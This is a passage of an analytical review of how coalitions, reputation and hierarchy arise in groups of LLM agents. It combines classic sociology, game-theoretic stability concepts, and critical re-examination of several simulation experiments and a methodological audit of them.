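# Coalitions, reputation and hierarchy in groups of more than three LLM agents

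## What three agents can show and what needs more

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. An LLM agent is an LLM with a role, a memory and a set of actions, such as sending a message, casting a vote or paying into a common fund. It repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result. Developers run several agents together to write software or negotiate, and social scientists use them as stand-ins for people in simulated societies. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of such simulations, covers 576 studies from 350 papers in its September 2026 version.

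A coalition is a subset of agents who coordinate their actions for a shared gain, such as two bidders who agree not to outbid one another. A coalition structure assigns every agent to exactly one coalition, which may contain a single agent or all of them (the grand coalition). Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, justify exclusive membership by arguing that computing budgets and limits on how much text a model can take in at once keep an agent from serving two teams in the same task. The definition leaves out agents that belong to two coalitions at once. Whether a structure lasts depends on whether anyone would gain by leaving it, and game theory has exact tests for this.

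An agent's reputation is the set of beliefs that others form about it from its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. Reputation matters most between agents who have never dealt with each other. Among such agents, it can support indirect reciprocity, in which third parties help an agent because it has helped others. They may learn of the agent's conduct through a public record or through gossip, meaning messages in which one agent tells another what it thinks of a third.

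Hierarchy is inequality among agents in authority, status or influence. Authority is a formal right to decide, assign work or reject it, and usually comes from the designer. Status is the competence or standing that others attribute to an agent. Influence is the measured change that one agent causes in what others believe or do. An agent can have one of these without the others. For example, a "manager" whose instructions nobody follows has authority without influence, and an agent with no title may determine the outcome by speaking first.

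### The triad as the smallest group

Much of this is already possible in a triad, a group of three. In *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group* (1902), the German sociologist Georg Simmel observed that a pair has no majority, whereas in a group of three, two members can override the third. In his example, a single servant tends to identify with the employer, but two servants tend to side together against the employer. Having two servants can also help the employer, who can use the jealousy between them to control both.

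The third member may also mediate between the other two, passing each side's claims to the other without the anger that came with them and leaving the decision to the parties. An arbitrator makes the decision for them. Or the third may profit from the quarrel, a position Simmel called *tertius gaudens*, the third who rejoices. Even a very small party can do this when two large ones are nearly equal, because it can tip the balance and set conditions for its support. The third may even provoke the quarrel, and *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* treats this case, divide and rule, as the more active role.

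In the 1950s, the American sociologist Theodore Caplow analyzed groups of three whose members differ in strength. Suppose their strengths are 3, 2 and 2. The strongest can dominate either of the others alone, but the two weaker members can prevail by combining their strength. Caplow assumed that members want to control others and avoid being controlled. A weak member who joins the strongest would still be controlled by it, but two weak members who join each other would be equals and could control the strongest together. They therefore prefer each other, which puts the strongest member at a disadvantage. This argument fails if the strengths are 5, 2 and 2, because the strongest member can then dominate the other two even if they combine.

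Under a rule from the psychologist Fritz Heider, a triad is balanced if the product of its three ties is +1, where a friendly tie counts as +1 and a hostile one as −1. If A and B are friends and both are hostile to C, the product is (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1, and nobody has a reason to change. If A is friends with both B and C, who are enemies, the product is −1, and Heider's theory predicts pressure on A to drop one of them or on B and C to make peace. *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory* (2026) lists just two stable patterns: three friends, and a friendly pair with a common enemy.

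The rule can be extended to any number of agents by applying it to every triad among them. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) explains that under the strict version, a fully balanced group contains at most two camps, with friendly relations inside each camp and hostile relations between them. A weaker version, also called clustering balance, counts three mutual enemies as balanced too, so it allows any number of camps.

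### Social balance among LLM agents

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested whether triads of LLM agents move toward these patterns. Each agent held a positive or negative tie toward each of the other two. A could like B while B disliked A, so each triad had six directed ties and 2⁶ = 64 possible starting configurations. Cisneros-Velarde ran each configuration 10 times, for 640 runs per setting. Each run had ten iterations, and in each iteration all agents revised all their ties at once. To revise its tie toward B, agent A saw how A and B each stood toward C, along with either its own current tie toward B (a mechanism called homophily) or B's tie toward A (influence). The prompt described the ties as relationships, appraisals or opinions. A run counted as balanced if every tie was mutual at the end and the triad satisfied at least the weaker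 rule.

The models were Llama 3 in two sizes, with 70 and 8 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. These are the percentages of runs that ended in balance:

| Ties described as, and mechanism | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.6 | 5.6 | refused to answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5 | 25.6 | 9.4 |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100.0 | 44.2 | 23.4 |
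| Appraisal, influence | 54.7 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.8 | 98.4 | 10.9 |
| Opinion, influence | 26.9 | 56.3 | 7.8 |

The wording mattered at least as much as the model. Under homophily, replacing "appraisal" with "opinion" took Llama 3 70B from balance in every run to balance in fewer than one in five, but made balance more common with the 8B model. It is hard to infer a settled social disposition from results that change this much with one word.

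Some of the balance does not come from the agents' interaction. Five of the 64 starting configurations (7.8%) are already balanced, and Mistral's rate in two settings is also 7.8%. Mistral's ties also changed very little, with no sign changes during the last five iterations in 99.8% of its runs. The effective sample is smaller than the number of runs because Cisneros-Velarde set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero. The ten runs from each starting configuration are therefore nearly identical. Thirteen of the 17 reported rates are whole multiples of 1/64, as expected if all ten runs from each start ended the same way.

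High rates of balance can also be misleading, because a model that answered "positive" to every question would produce perfect balance without ever taking a side. Only the two-against-one patterns show agents siding with someone against someone else. The balanced triads of both Llama models were overwhelmingly all-friends, and Cisneros-Velarde suggests that the models' safety training may explain this. Mistral produced the largest share of triads with three mutual enemies. Llama 3 70B spread its outcomes evenly over the balanced patterns when the ties were opinions and the mechanism was homophily, but it reached balance least often in that setting.

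*The PIMMUR Principles* later re-ran the experiment without its most artificial feature, the explicit list of who likes whom. Three agents instead held a group discussion and had to infer friendship or hostility from what the others said. The share of balanced triads fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Letting the agents interact made almost no difference by itself. Giving them diverse personal profiles lowered the share by 14 percentage points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26. Agents who had befriended two agents hostile to each other often remarked on the awkwardness and kept both friends. The paper concludes that balance "vanishes" under these conditions. That is too strong if the re-run kept the original 64 starts, as its 640 runs suggest, because 34.4% is still more than four times the rate at which random signs come out balanced. But the re-run shows that a good part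 of the original effect came from giving the agents the relationships in the form the theory uses.

Cisneros-Velarde also ran groups of six and ten agents, from ten random starts per setting. A group counted as balanced only if every triad in it was balanced, and there are 20 triads among six agents and 120 among ten. Llama 3 70B, the most successful model in triads, balanced at most four of its ten six-agent groups in any setting. With ten agents, it succeeded in only two runs, both in the same setting. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, had balanced 5.6% of triads with relationships and homophily, but it balanced every larger group in that setting. With opinions and influence, it failed in all the six-agent groups and succeeded in all the ten-agent ones.

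Lucky starting ties cannot explain those successes. Under the weaker rule, each balanced pattern corresponds to one way of dividing the group into camps. Six agents can be divided in 203 ways, but there are 2³⁰ possible sets of signs, so only about one set in five million is balanced. The successes could still come from agents all giving the same answer, because a group in which everyone rejects everyone also passes the weaker test, and Cisneros-Velarde reports a drift toward negative ties in the larger groups. Prompts also grew with group size, since each agent had to read the ties of all the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of group size and prompt length. Still, for either Llama model, nobody could have predicted the larger groups' results from those of the triads.

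### What a fourth and a fifth agent add

The choice of game can also limit what three agents can show. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested pairs of agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and groups of three in a public goods game. Both are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. In the public goods game, each agent either kept 10 units or contributed them to a pool, which the program multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o played ten rounds in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation rose with the multiplier and declined toward the end of the game.

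According to the methods section, three is the smallest group in which "coalition-like behaviour" can arise. But according to the discussion, a fixed group of three "precludes examination of larger-group phenomena", including coalition formation. Guo and colleagues quote this limitation as if it applied to groups of two to three agents, but it concerns only the three-agent game.

The payoffs explain the limitation better than the number of agents does. With a multiplier of 2, two agents who contribute 10 units each earn 2 × 20 / 3 − 10 = 3.3 units each, while the third, who contributes nothing, earns 13.3. The contributors cannot exclude the third agent from the gain, and adding ten more agents to the same public goods game would not change that. A three-agent game with majority votes or exclusive deals would let pairs form and break up.

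Simmel thought that a group of three differs sharply from a pair, while groups of four or more mostly extend the forms that three already have. This is persuasive for the roles he had in mind, since a majority, a mediator and a third party who profits from the others' conflict can all exist in a group of three. A larger group may even behave like a smaller one, as when ten agents settle into two solid camps that face each other much as two parties would. But Simmel underrated how many arrangements need at least two members on each side of a division, and so at least four in total.

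Three agents can form 5 coalition structures: all together, all apart, or one of three pairs with the remaining agent alone. Four agents can form 15, five can form 52 and ten can form 115,975. The total for each larger group comes from adding one agent and summing, over every possible set of agents outside its coalition, the number of ways to divide that set. Most structures differ only in which agents are in which coalition, so these totals exaggerate the variety. Counted by coalition sizes alone, there are 3 arrangements for three agents, 7 for five and 42 for ten.

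Three agents can form a pair against a lone agent, but two rival pairs need at least four. An experimenter can still learn a good deal about loyalty from a triad by watching agent A drop B for C and go back again. But each switch ends the old coalition and leaves one agent alone. With four agents in two pairs, a member who switches also leaves its former partner alone. Five is the smallest group in which an agent can switch from one coalition to another without breaking up the one it leaves, by moving from a coalition of three to a coalition of two. The two agents left behind can then retaliate as a coalition.

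Three agents are enough for gossip, since B can tell A what C is like and A can treat C accordingly. A can check B's report against any dealings it has had with C, but comparing it with a second informant's report takes a fourth agent. Without either check, A cannot tell a false report from a true one. The number of rounds may also matter. Huynh and colleagues warn that their ten rounds may have been too few for reputations to build up at all.

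Three agents can also form a chain of command, with one instructing a second and the second instructing a third, or a group in which one subordinate has two superiors. In *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II*, Simmel describes such a subordinate as crushed between its superiors' interests if it is wholly dependent, but able to profit from their dispute if it has some power of its own. A hierarchy with two middle managers who each have one subordinate needs five agents, including the one at the top. In a chain of three, a top agent that relies on its deputy's reports has no comparable team to judge them against. With two branches, it can compare the managers' results, and the managers have a reason to compete or to agree on what they report.

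## How results change with group size and experimental design

Testing whether a small group's behavior predicts a larger group's requires running the same task at several sizes and changing nothing else. In the social-balance experiments, the prompts also got longer as the groups grew. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a game in which each agent deals with one partner at a time, so an agent reads about the same amount of text whether the group has two members or ten thousand.

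### A coordination game at many sizes

The game is a version of the naming game, which researchers use to study how a convention can spread without anyone imposing it. At each step, the program draws two agents at random. They simultaneously choose one of two words, such as "her" or "his", and then see each other's choice. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, including both agents' words and the points it received. All agents in a group run on the same LLM and start with empty memories. In a group of N agents, a run ends when at least 98% of the last 3N encounters were matches, or after 1,000 rounds of N encounters each.

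The preprint of the same title (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt, which casts the LLM as an observer who predicts what "Player 1" will do in a 100-round game with "Player 2". The prompt never mentions a group, and "Player 2" is whichever agent the program drew for that encounter. Agents therefore cannot form an opinion of anyone in particular or know how large the group is, so any effect of group size has to come from the encounters themselves.

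Querying an LLM for every choice in a group of thousands would cost too much. Flint and colleagues instead extracted the LLM's probability of choosing each word in each possible memory state, and let simulated agents draw their choices from a table of these probabilities. When agents choose between two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five encounters has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 possible states. In one check reported in the preprint, they compared the table with 1,000 live answers in each of 64 memory states. Four states differed significantly, compared with about three expected by chance.

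Flint and colleagues compared individual and collective bias in groups of 24 agents, using eleven word pairs and four LLMs (GPT-4o, Phi-4, Qwen QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B). Individual bias is the probability that an agent with an empty memory chooses a given word, and collective bias is the share of 1,000 runs in which the group settles on that word. The two would be equal if interaction made no difference. Some groups amplified the individual preference. Others settled mostly on one word although their members had started neutral, and a few settled on the word their members initially disfavored. The direction also depended on the LLM. Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT and Llama groups converged on "his", although their individual biases were almost the same.

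Collective bias grew with group size, with most of the increase occurring by 100 agents. GPT-4o agents with empty memories are neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, groups of ten in 72.0%, groups of 100 in 98.1%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all.

An experiment with three agents would have shown the direction of this bias but not its strength. For other word pairs, three-agent results are misleading. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", and Llama groups reverse this preference only when they have six or more agents. Small Llama groups reach agreement when choosing between "less" and "more", but beyond a certain size, agreement becomes rarer as the group grows.

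Chance explains much of the difference. In a small group, a few lucky matches can fill most memories with the same word, and the group locks in on it within a few rounds. In a large group the lucky streaks for the two words largely cancel out, so what decides the outcome is how the LLM tends to respond to a mixed memory. Flint and colleagues describe this limit with a mean-field equation, which ignores chance and follows only the share of agents in each memory state:

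dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts the agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those arriving. The shares stop changing when all agents remember only the same word. This consensus is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, so large groups never settle. For GPT-4o, both are stable for all eleven word pairs, according to the preprint's calculations. A large GPT-4o group in which every agent already used the less favored word would therefore keep it. The favored word wins only because the groups start with empty memories.

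Above a critical size, every run that reaches consensus ends as the equation predicts. That size depends on the model and the word pair, ranging from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

Collective bias still grew when the payoffs, memory length or temperature changed, and when agents exchanged short justifications. It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond this game, in which any agent could meet any other and the two partners always won or lost together. Larger groups need not be more predictable when agents can gain at one another's expense and the number of possible coalition structures rises steeply with each new member.

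### Following the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let agents see the opinions of the whole group. Each agent supports one of two opinions, A or B, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of what all the others support, and asks it to choose one of the two opinions. The agent receives no reward, has no memory of earlier steps and does not see its own previous answer.

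The state of the group is m = (N_A − N_B)/N, which runs from −1, when all support B, to +1, when all support A. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fits the probability that an agent chooses A for almost all of the nine LLMs and 100 pairs of opinions they tried:

P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1, so P stays between 0 and 1. The majority force β measures how sharply agents respond to the balance of opinion, and at β = 0 they answer at random. The bias h is the LLM's own leaning, positive if it favors A.

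With β = 2 and h = 0.1 (values chosen here for illustration), 50 agents lean slightly toward A. If 15 support A and 35 support B, then m = −0.4, β(m + h) = −0.6, tanh(−0.6) = −0.54 and P = 0.23. A loses supporters on average, because 30% of the group supports A but an agent who answers afresh picks A only 23% of the time. The decline levels off when about 48 of the 50 support B. If the same agents start evenly divided, P is 0.60, and A grows until it has about 49 supporters. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether A starts with more or fewer than about 20 supporters.

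A stronger leaning removes the trap. With h = 0.3 and the same 15 supporters, P is 0.40. Each agent is still more likely to pick B, but 40% exceeds A's current 30%, so A recovers. The border between the two cases, for β above 1, is

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

which gives 0.27 for β = 2. Below it, a group can stay for a very long time on the side its members disfavor. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the border for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the border by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavored side, for 20 opinion pairs per LLM, and it separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

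Most of these runs used 50 agents. De Marzo and colleagues refitted the formula at 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents for three of the LLMs (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini) and three opinion pairs. The S-shaped curve fitted at every size. As groups grew, the majority force held steady or rose slightly and the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups should get stuck at least as easily as smaller ones. The suggested reason is that a longer list of other agents' opinions dilutes the LLM's own leaning. If so, the cause may be the length of the list and not the size of the group, and an agent that saw only 20 opinions from a group of 500 might behave like a member of a group of 20.

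The fits do not cover groups of three, where even the same rule would produce different results. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group of 50 that agrees on B can leave that consensus only if about 20 agents happen to support A at the same time, whereas two unlikely answers are enough in a group of three. A majority that lasts in a large group may therefore not last in a small one, even if each agent follows the majority in the same way.

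Adding agents that always support one opinion can also tip a group towards it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, which were choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". The ordinary agents switched opinion and did not switch back after the 35 left. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and a non-renewable alternative, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. According to the theory, it would take 15 to tip the illustrative group above from A to B.

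The paper uses "misalignment", a strong word here, to mean that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it reaches after an even start. This can happen with "pizza" and "pasta" as well as with questions of policy. A lasting majority is also not a coalition, because these agents share no gain and do not coordinate, and each only answers a question about a list.

### Controls before calling a result social

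A no-memory baseline can help show whether members of such a group are loyal to one another or only appear so from their votes. The experimenter runs the game again, showing agents the current state but withholding their history, and counts only the behavior that disappears as loyalty or reputation. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats missing memory as a flaw in a simulation of people. That is reasonable for the main experiment, but the version without memory is still needed for comparison.

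Names and positions can also produce apparent social preferences. An LLM may favor a certain name or the first item in a list, and agents that run on the same LLM will share that bias. De Marzo and colleagues gave every agent a new random two-character name at each step and shuffled the list, and Flint and colleagues randomized the order of the two words. Reputation experiments cannot rename agents at every step, because agents must recognize one another, but experimenters can reassign names between runs and rotate who speaks first. If "Agent 1" becomes the leader no matter which agent has that name, the result is due to the name.

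Instructions in a prompt can also increase or reduce the behavior being tested. *The PIMMUR Principles* re-ran an experiment on fake news whose prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Deleting that instruction lowered the share of agents who believed the news from 56.1% to 32.8%. In another experiment, where a chain of 15 agents passed on a message, the message lost its meaning faster without the original prompt's instruction to be as accurate as possible.

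The paper's name combines the initials of six requirements, which it checked for each of its 576 studies. The percentages leave out studies that reported too little to judge:

| Requirement | What a study must do | Studies that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Give agents differing backgrounds, traits or roles | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Let one agent's output affect another | 92.6 |
| Memory | Let agents keep a history or state between rounds | 83.5 |
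| Minimal control | Avoid instructions that steer agents to the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Keep the purpose of the experiment from being obvious | 37.7 |
| Realism | Compare the outcome with data on people | 36.1 |

Only 14 studies passed all six criteria, and the other 91.1% failed at least one. Only 17.3% of studies using strategic games and social dilemmas passed on unawareness. Among the subset using games with hidden roles, where players form alliances and lie about their loyalties, 6.7% passed on unawareness and 13.3% on minimal control.

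To test unawareness, the audit gave six recent LLMs the instructions from each study and asked what the experiment was about, and they answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. An earlier pilot with older LLMs had found 50.8%, and the paper infers that the problem grows as LLMs become more capable. But the pilot covered 39 papers, so some of the difference may come from the choice of studies. Recognition is also only a warning sign, because an LLM that can name a game when asked may not use that knowledge while playing. In the naming game, knowing the theory would not reveal which word should win.

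The figures for minimal control are less reliable, because LLMs judged the studies and disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra found no steering in 28.0% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash found none in 73.1%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the six LLM judges' agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the LLM judges mistook ordinary personality descriptions for steering. Leading prompts are clearly common, but the judges disagreed too much to show that exactly half of the field uses them.

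Rewording the prompt is another easy check. De Marzo and colleagues tried five introductions to the list of opinions, presenting it as a survey, a group discussion and so on. Agents followed the majority under all five, but β and h shifted enough that an opinion pair could trap a group under one wording and not under another. The evidence that these LLMs follow majorities is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they behave on any particular issue.

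These experiments lack a control that mixes different LLMs in one group. Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues both used copies of a single LLM in each group. Ten copies that agree may only be giving the same answer ten times, and different personal profiles do not fully solve this, since the same LLM plays all of them. A study can also meet the audit's profile requirement by giving its agents roles, even if they all use the same LLM. Even a mixed group might share some biases. De Marzo and colleagues found that LLMs from different companies mostly leaned the same way on the same issues, though less consistently than LLMs from the same company.

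### Comparison with human groups

Whether an experiment needs human data depends on its claim. *The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies concerned only with what a group of machines does. A company that wants to know whether its agents will collude needs to test them with prompts and tools like those it will deploy, and has little use for a human benchmark. A claim that agents behave as people would needs data on people, and a match between the agents' average and the human average is weak evidence for it.

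In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. Each round, an agent chose one action to play against all its neighbors. In each pairing, two cooperators earned 7 units each, two defectors earned nothing, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 10 while the cooperator earned nothing. Agents saw their neighbors' last choices and earnings. The prompt called the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognize. It also described the neighbors as human, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues report that this substantially changed the agents' behavior.

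They first tried nine LLMs on a lattice, a regular grid in which 625 agents had four neighbors each. The LLMs' cooperation rates differed markedly, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average came closest to the human one. That choice makes the later agreement in averages less impressive than it would otherwise be. They then compared it with people on the lattice and on an uneven network, where participants had between 2 and 16 neighbors. In each case they also ran a version that changed everyone's neighbors every round. The table gives the average percentage of rounds in which a participant cooperated, with the standard deviation across participants in brackets:

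| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbors | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Lattice, changing neighbors | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbors | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
| Uneven, changing neighbors | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

The average cooperation rates of people and Llama agents differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, and in both populations cooperation fell early and then leveled off. Some people cooperated often and others hardly ever, whereas the Llama agents stayed much closer to their average in three of the four cases. In the fourth, an uneven network with fixed neighbors, the agents varied almost as much as people did, possibly because some agents had far more neighbors than others.

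Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also built a simple baseline in which every participant cooperates at random, with a probability equal to the human average. In two of the four cases, this baseline came closer to the human distribution of cooperation rates than the Llama agents did. It had the advantage of starting from the correct average, but it used no information about the game itself.

The agents also responded to their neighbors differently from people. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the number of neighbors who cooperated, with one line after they had cooperated themselves and another after they had defected. On the fixed lattice, the Llama agents' response after a defection sloped the opposite way. After cooperating, their probability of cooperating again typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the agents with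 random players reduced this error to about 26 points, so some of the gap may reflect human inconsistency, but most of it remained. These errors matter for studying reputation, which works only through how agents respond to what others have done.

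## What makes a coalition stable

A coalition of two agents may break up as soon as a third agent offers one of them more. To study this, game theorists start with a value function v. For any set S of agents, v(S) is the total that its members can secure by working together without the others, and the empty set has a value of 0. If agents can divide their total as they like, a proposed division is stable when it gives no subset of the group a reason to leave.

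### Dividing a gain so that nobody leaves

The core is the set of divisions that give no subset of agents a reason to leave the group. A division is in the core if the amounts the agents receive add up to v(N), the value the whole group N can obtain, and the members of every subset S together receive at least v(S), the value they could obtain on their own.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse team of three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can each earn 10 alone, and agent 3 can earn 4. Agents 1 and 2 can earn 26 as a pair, either of them can earn 16 in a pair with agent 3, and all three can earn 36 together. An equal division of the 36 is not in the core, because agents 1 and 2 would receive a total of 24 and could earn 26 by leaving together. Giving agents 1 and 2 about 14.67 each and agent 3 about 6.67 is in the core, because every agent and every pair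 then receives more than it could earn separately.

Some games have no such division. Suppose three agents divide 1 unit by majority vote, so that any two of them can take all of it. Then v(S) is 1 if S has two or more members and 0 otherwise. A division in the core would have to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each agent appears in two of these conditions, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The agents would need 1.5 units in total, but they have only 1, so the core is empty. For example, if A and B agree on half each, C can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4. B can then win C over by offering 0.5, and the bargaining can go on forever.

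Adding agents does not make a coalition stable. If any k of n agents can take the whole unit, then by the same reasoning a stable division requires a total of n/k units, which is 1.67 for five agents under majority rule and 1.98 for 101. A voting game of this kind has a non-empty core only if at least one agent has a veto, as every agent does when the vote must be unanimous.

When the core is empty, agents may still reach an agreement, but some majority could always do better by breaking it. The coalition that survives then depends on rules such as who makes the first offer, how many offers are allowed and whether promises are binding. These rules may explain the alliances observed in such a game better than any loyalty among the agents does.

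### Choosing partners when the shares are fixed

Agents often cannot bargain over shares and can only choose whom to work with. Game theorists model this as a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and does not care how the remaining agents group themselves. The model suits work teams better than rival coalitions, such as those in an election, whose chances depend on whether their opponents unite.

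A coalition structure is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another coalition or be alone. It is individually stable if no agent would rather be alone, and any agent who would rather join another coalition would make at least one of that coalition's members worse off by joining. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming a new coalition together.

The warehouse agents can illustrate the differences if the rules now require partners to share equally:

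| Coalition structure | Agents 1, 2 and 3 receive | Nash-stable | Individually stable | Core-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apart | 10, 10, 4 | no | no | no |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 alone | 13, 13, 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 alone | 8, 10, 8 | no | no | no |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 alone | 10, 8, 8 | no | no | no |
| All together | 12, 12, 12 | yes | yes | no |

The grand coalition is Nash-stable because any agent that left by itself would earn less. But agents 1 and 2 could leave together and earn 13 each. If they did, agent 3 would want to rejoin them, so the new arrangement would not be Nash-stable. Agent 3's wish to rejoin would not break individual stability, because the pair would earn less if they admitted agent 3.

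The right test of stability depends on what agents can do. Nash stability assumes that a coalition cannot turn a newcomer away and that agents leave one at a time, so it gives little assurance when agents can exchange private messages and plan to leave together.

### A coalition game for LLM agents

Guo and colleagues built their LLM Coalition Formation Game on this theory. Each agent has a capability profile, which consists of scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. To find a coalition's coverage, they take the best score any member has in each skill and average the three. They then subtract a coordination cost that depends on the number of members, k:

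v(S) = coverage(S) − 0.15 · k^1.3

Each member receives an equal share, v(S)/k.

In their worked example, the three agents have the profiles (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). Guo and colleagues compute the values of the first pair and of the grand coalition, and conclude that the third agent's skills are not worth the extra coordination. The formula also gives the values they omit:

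| Coalition | Coverage | Cost | Value | Each member's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Every agent does best alone, so the only stable structure has no partnerships. Making coordination free would not change this. Agents 1 and 2 would then get 0.29 each as a pair, while agent 1 would get 0.46 alone. Equal division is a strange rule for a value that represents the quality of an answer, since partners who find the right answer both have all of it. But giving every member the coalition's full value would not make these agents join forces either, because the coordination cost by itself outweighs the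 added coverage.

The experiments used six other agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. By the formula, each of these agents is worth between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, but gets only 0.16 to 0.19 in a pair and less in a larger coalition. The final stability check included the option of leaving to work alone, and Guo and colleagues scored the answers of single agents. Still, the average coalition had 2.1 members.

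In one episode, agent 1 started alone, then joined agents 2 and 3, explaining that its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. The group later settled into a structure that counted as stable. According to the formula, joining agents 2 and 3 reduced agent 1's share from 0.57 to 0.04.

Guo and colleagues allow for imperfect choices by assuming that an agent reliably prefers one coalition to another only if its share there is larger by more than a margin ε. They estimate ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. But for each of the six agents, being alone beats the best available pair by more than 0.33, so even agents with these margins should have stayed alone. The estimates are also lenient, since ε marks the point at which agents pick the worse coalition less than half the time, which may be little better than chance.

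A more likely explanation is that the agents were not using the cost formula. The full prompt includes the capability scores and an instruction to assess performance and communication overhead, but not the formula. In a sample of reasoning, an agent values its two-member coalition at 0.42 and then puts its own share at 0.14, although half would be 0.21.

### Two guarantees of stability

Guo and colleagues prove one theorem about when a Nash-stable structure exists and another about how often agents reach one. The existence theorem requires a value gap δ, meaning that any two coalitions an agent could join give it either the same share or shares that differ by at least δ. It also requires that replacing a member with one who is at least as good at everything never lowers a coalition's value, and that every move that benefits the agent making it raises the total value of all coalitions. If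 these conditions hold and ε is below δ/2, a Nash-stable structure exists, and agents can find it by moving one at a time. Each move raises the total and there are finitely many structures, so the agents must eventually reach one where no agent benefits from moving.

A case with two agents shows why the condition on total value is needed. A strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, but as a pair they get about 0.32 each. The weak agent wants to join when they are apart, and the strong agent wants to leave when they are paired, so neither structure is Nash-stable. When the weak agent joins, it gains 0.07, but the total falls from 1.10 to 0.63. If the strong agent could refuse, they would stay apart.

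For their six agents, Guo and colleagues report a δ of about 0.08, so ε would have to be below about 0.04. They acknowledge that the measured values of ε are more than three times that. The profiles they publish imply an even stricter limit. One GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 in a pair with one of the Claude agents, so δ is at most about 0.003 and ε would have to be below 0.002. These agents have a stable structure, in which each agent is alone, but the theorem does not show that agents this imprecise would find it.

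The other theorem replaces precision with consistency, the probability p that an agent repeats its choice when asked the same question again. An agent that consistently prefers a poor coalition will at least stay in it. The theorem states that

Pr(stable) ≥ p^K · q^(M−K) · γ

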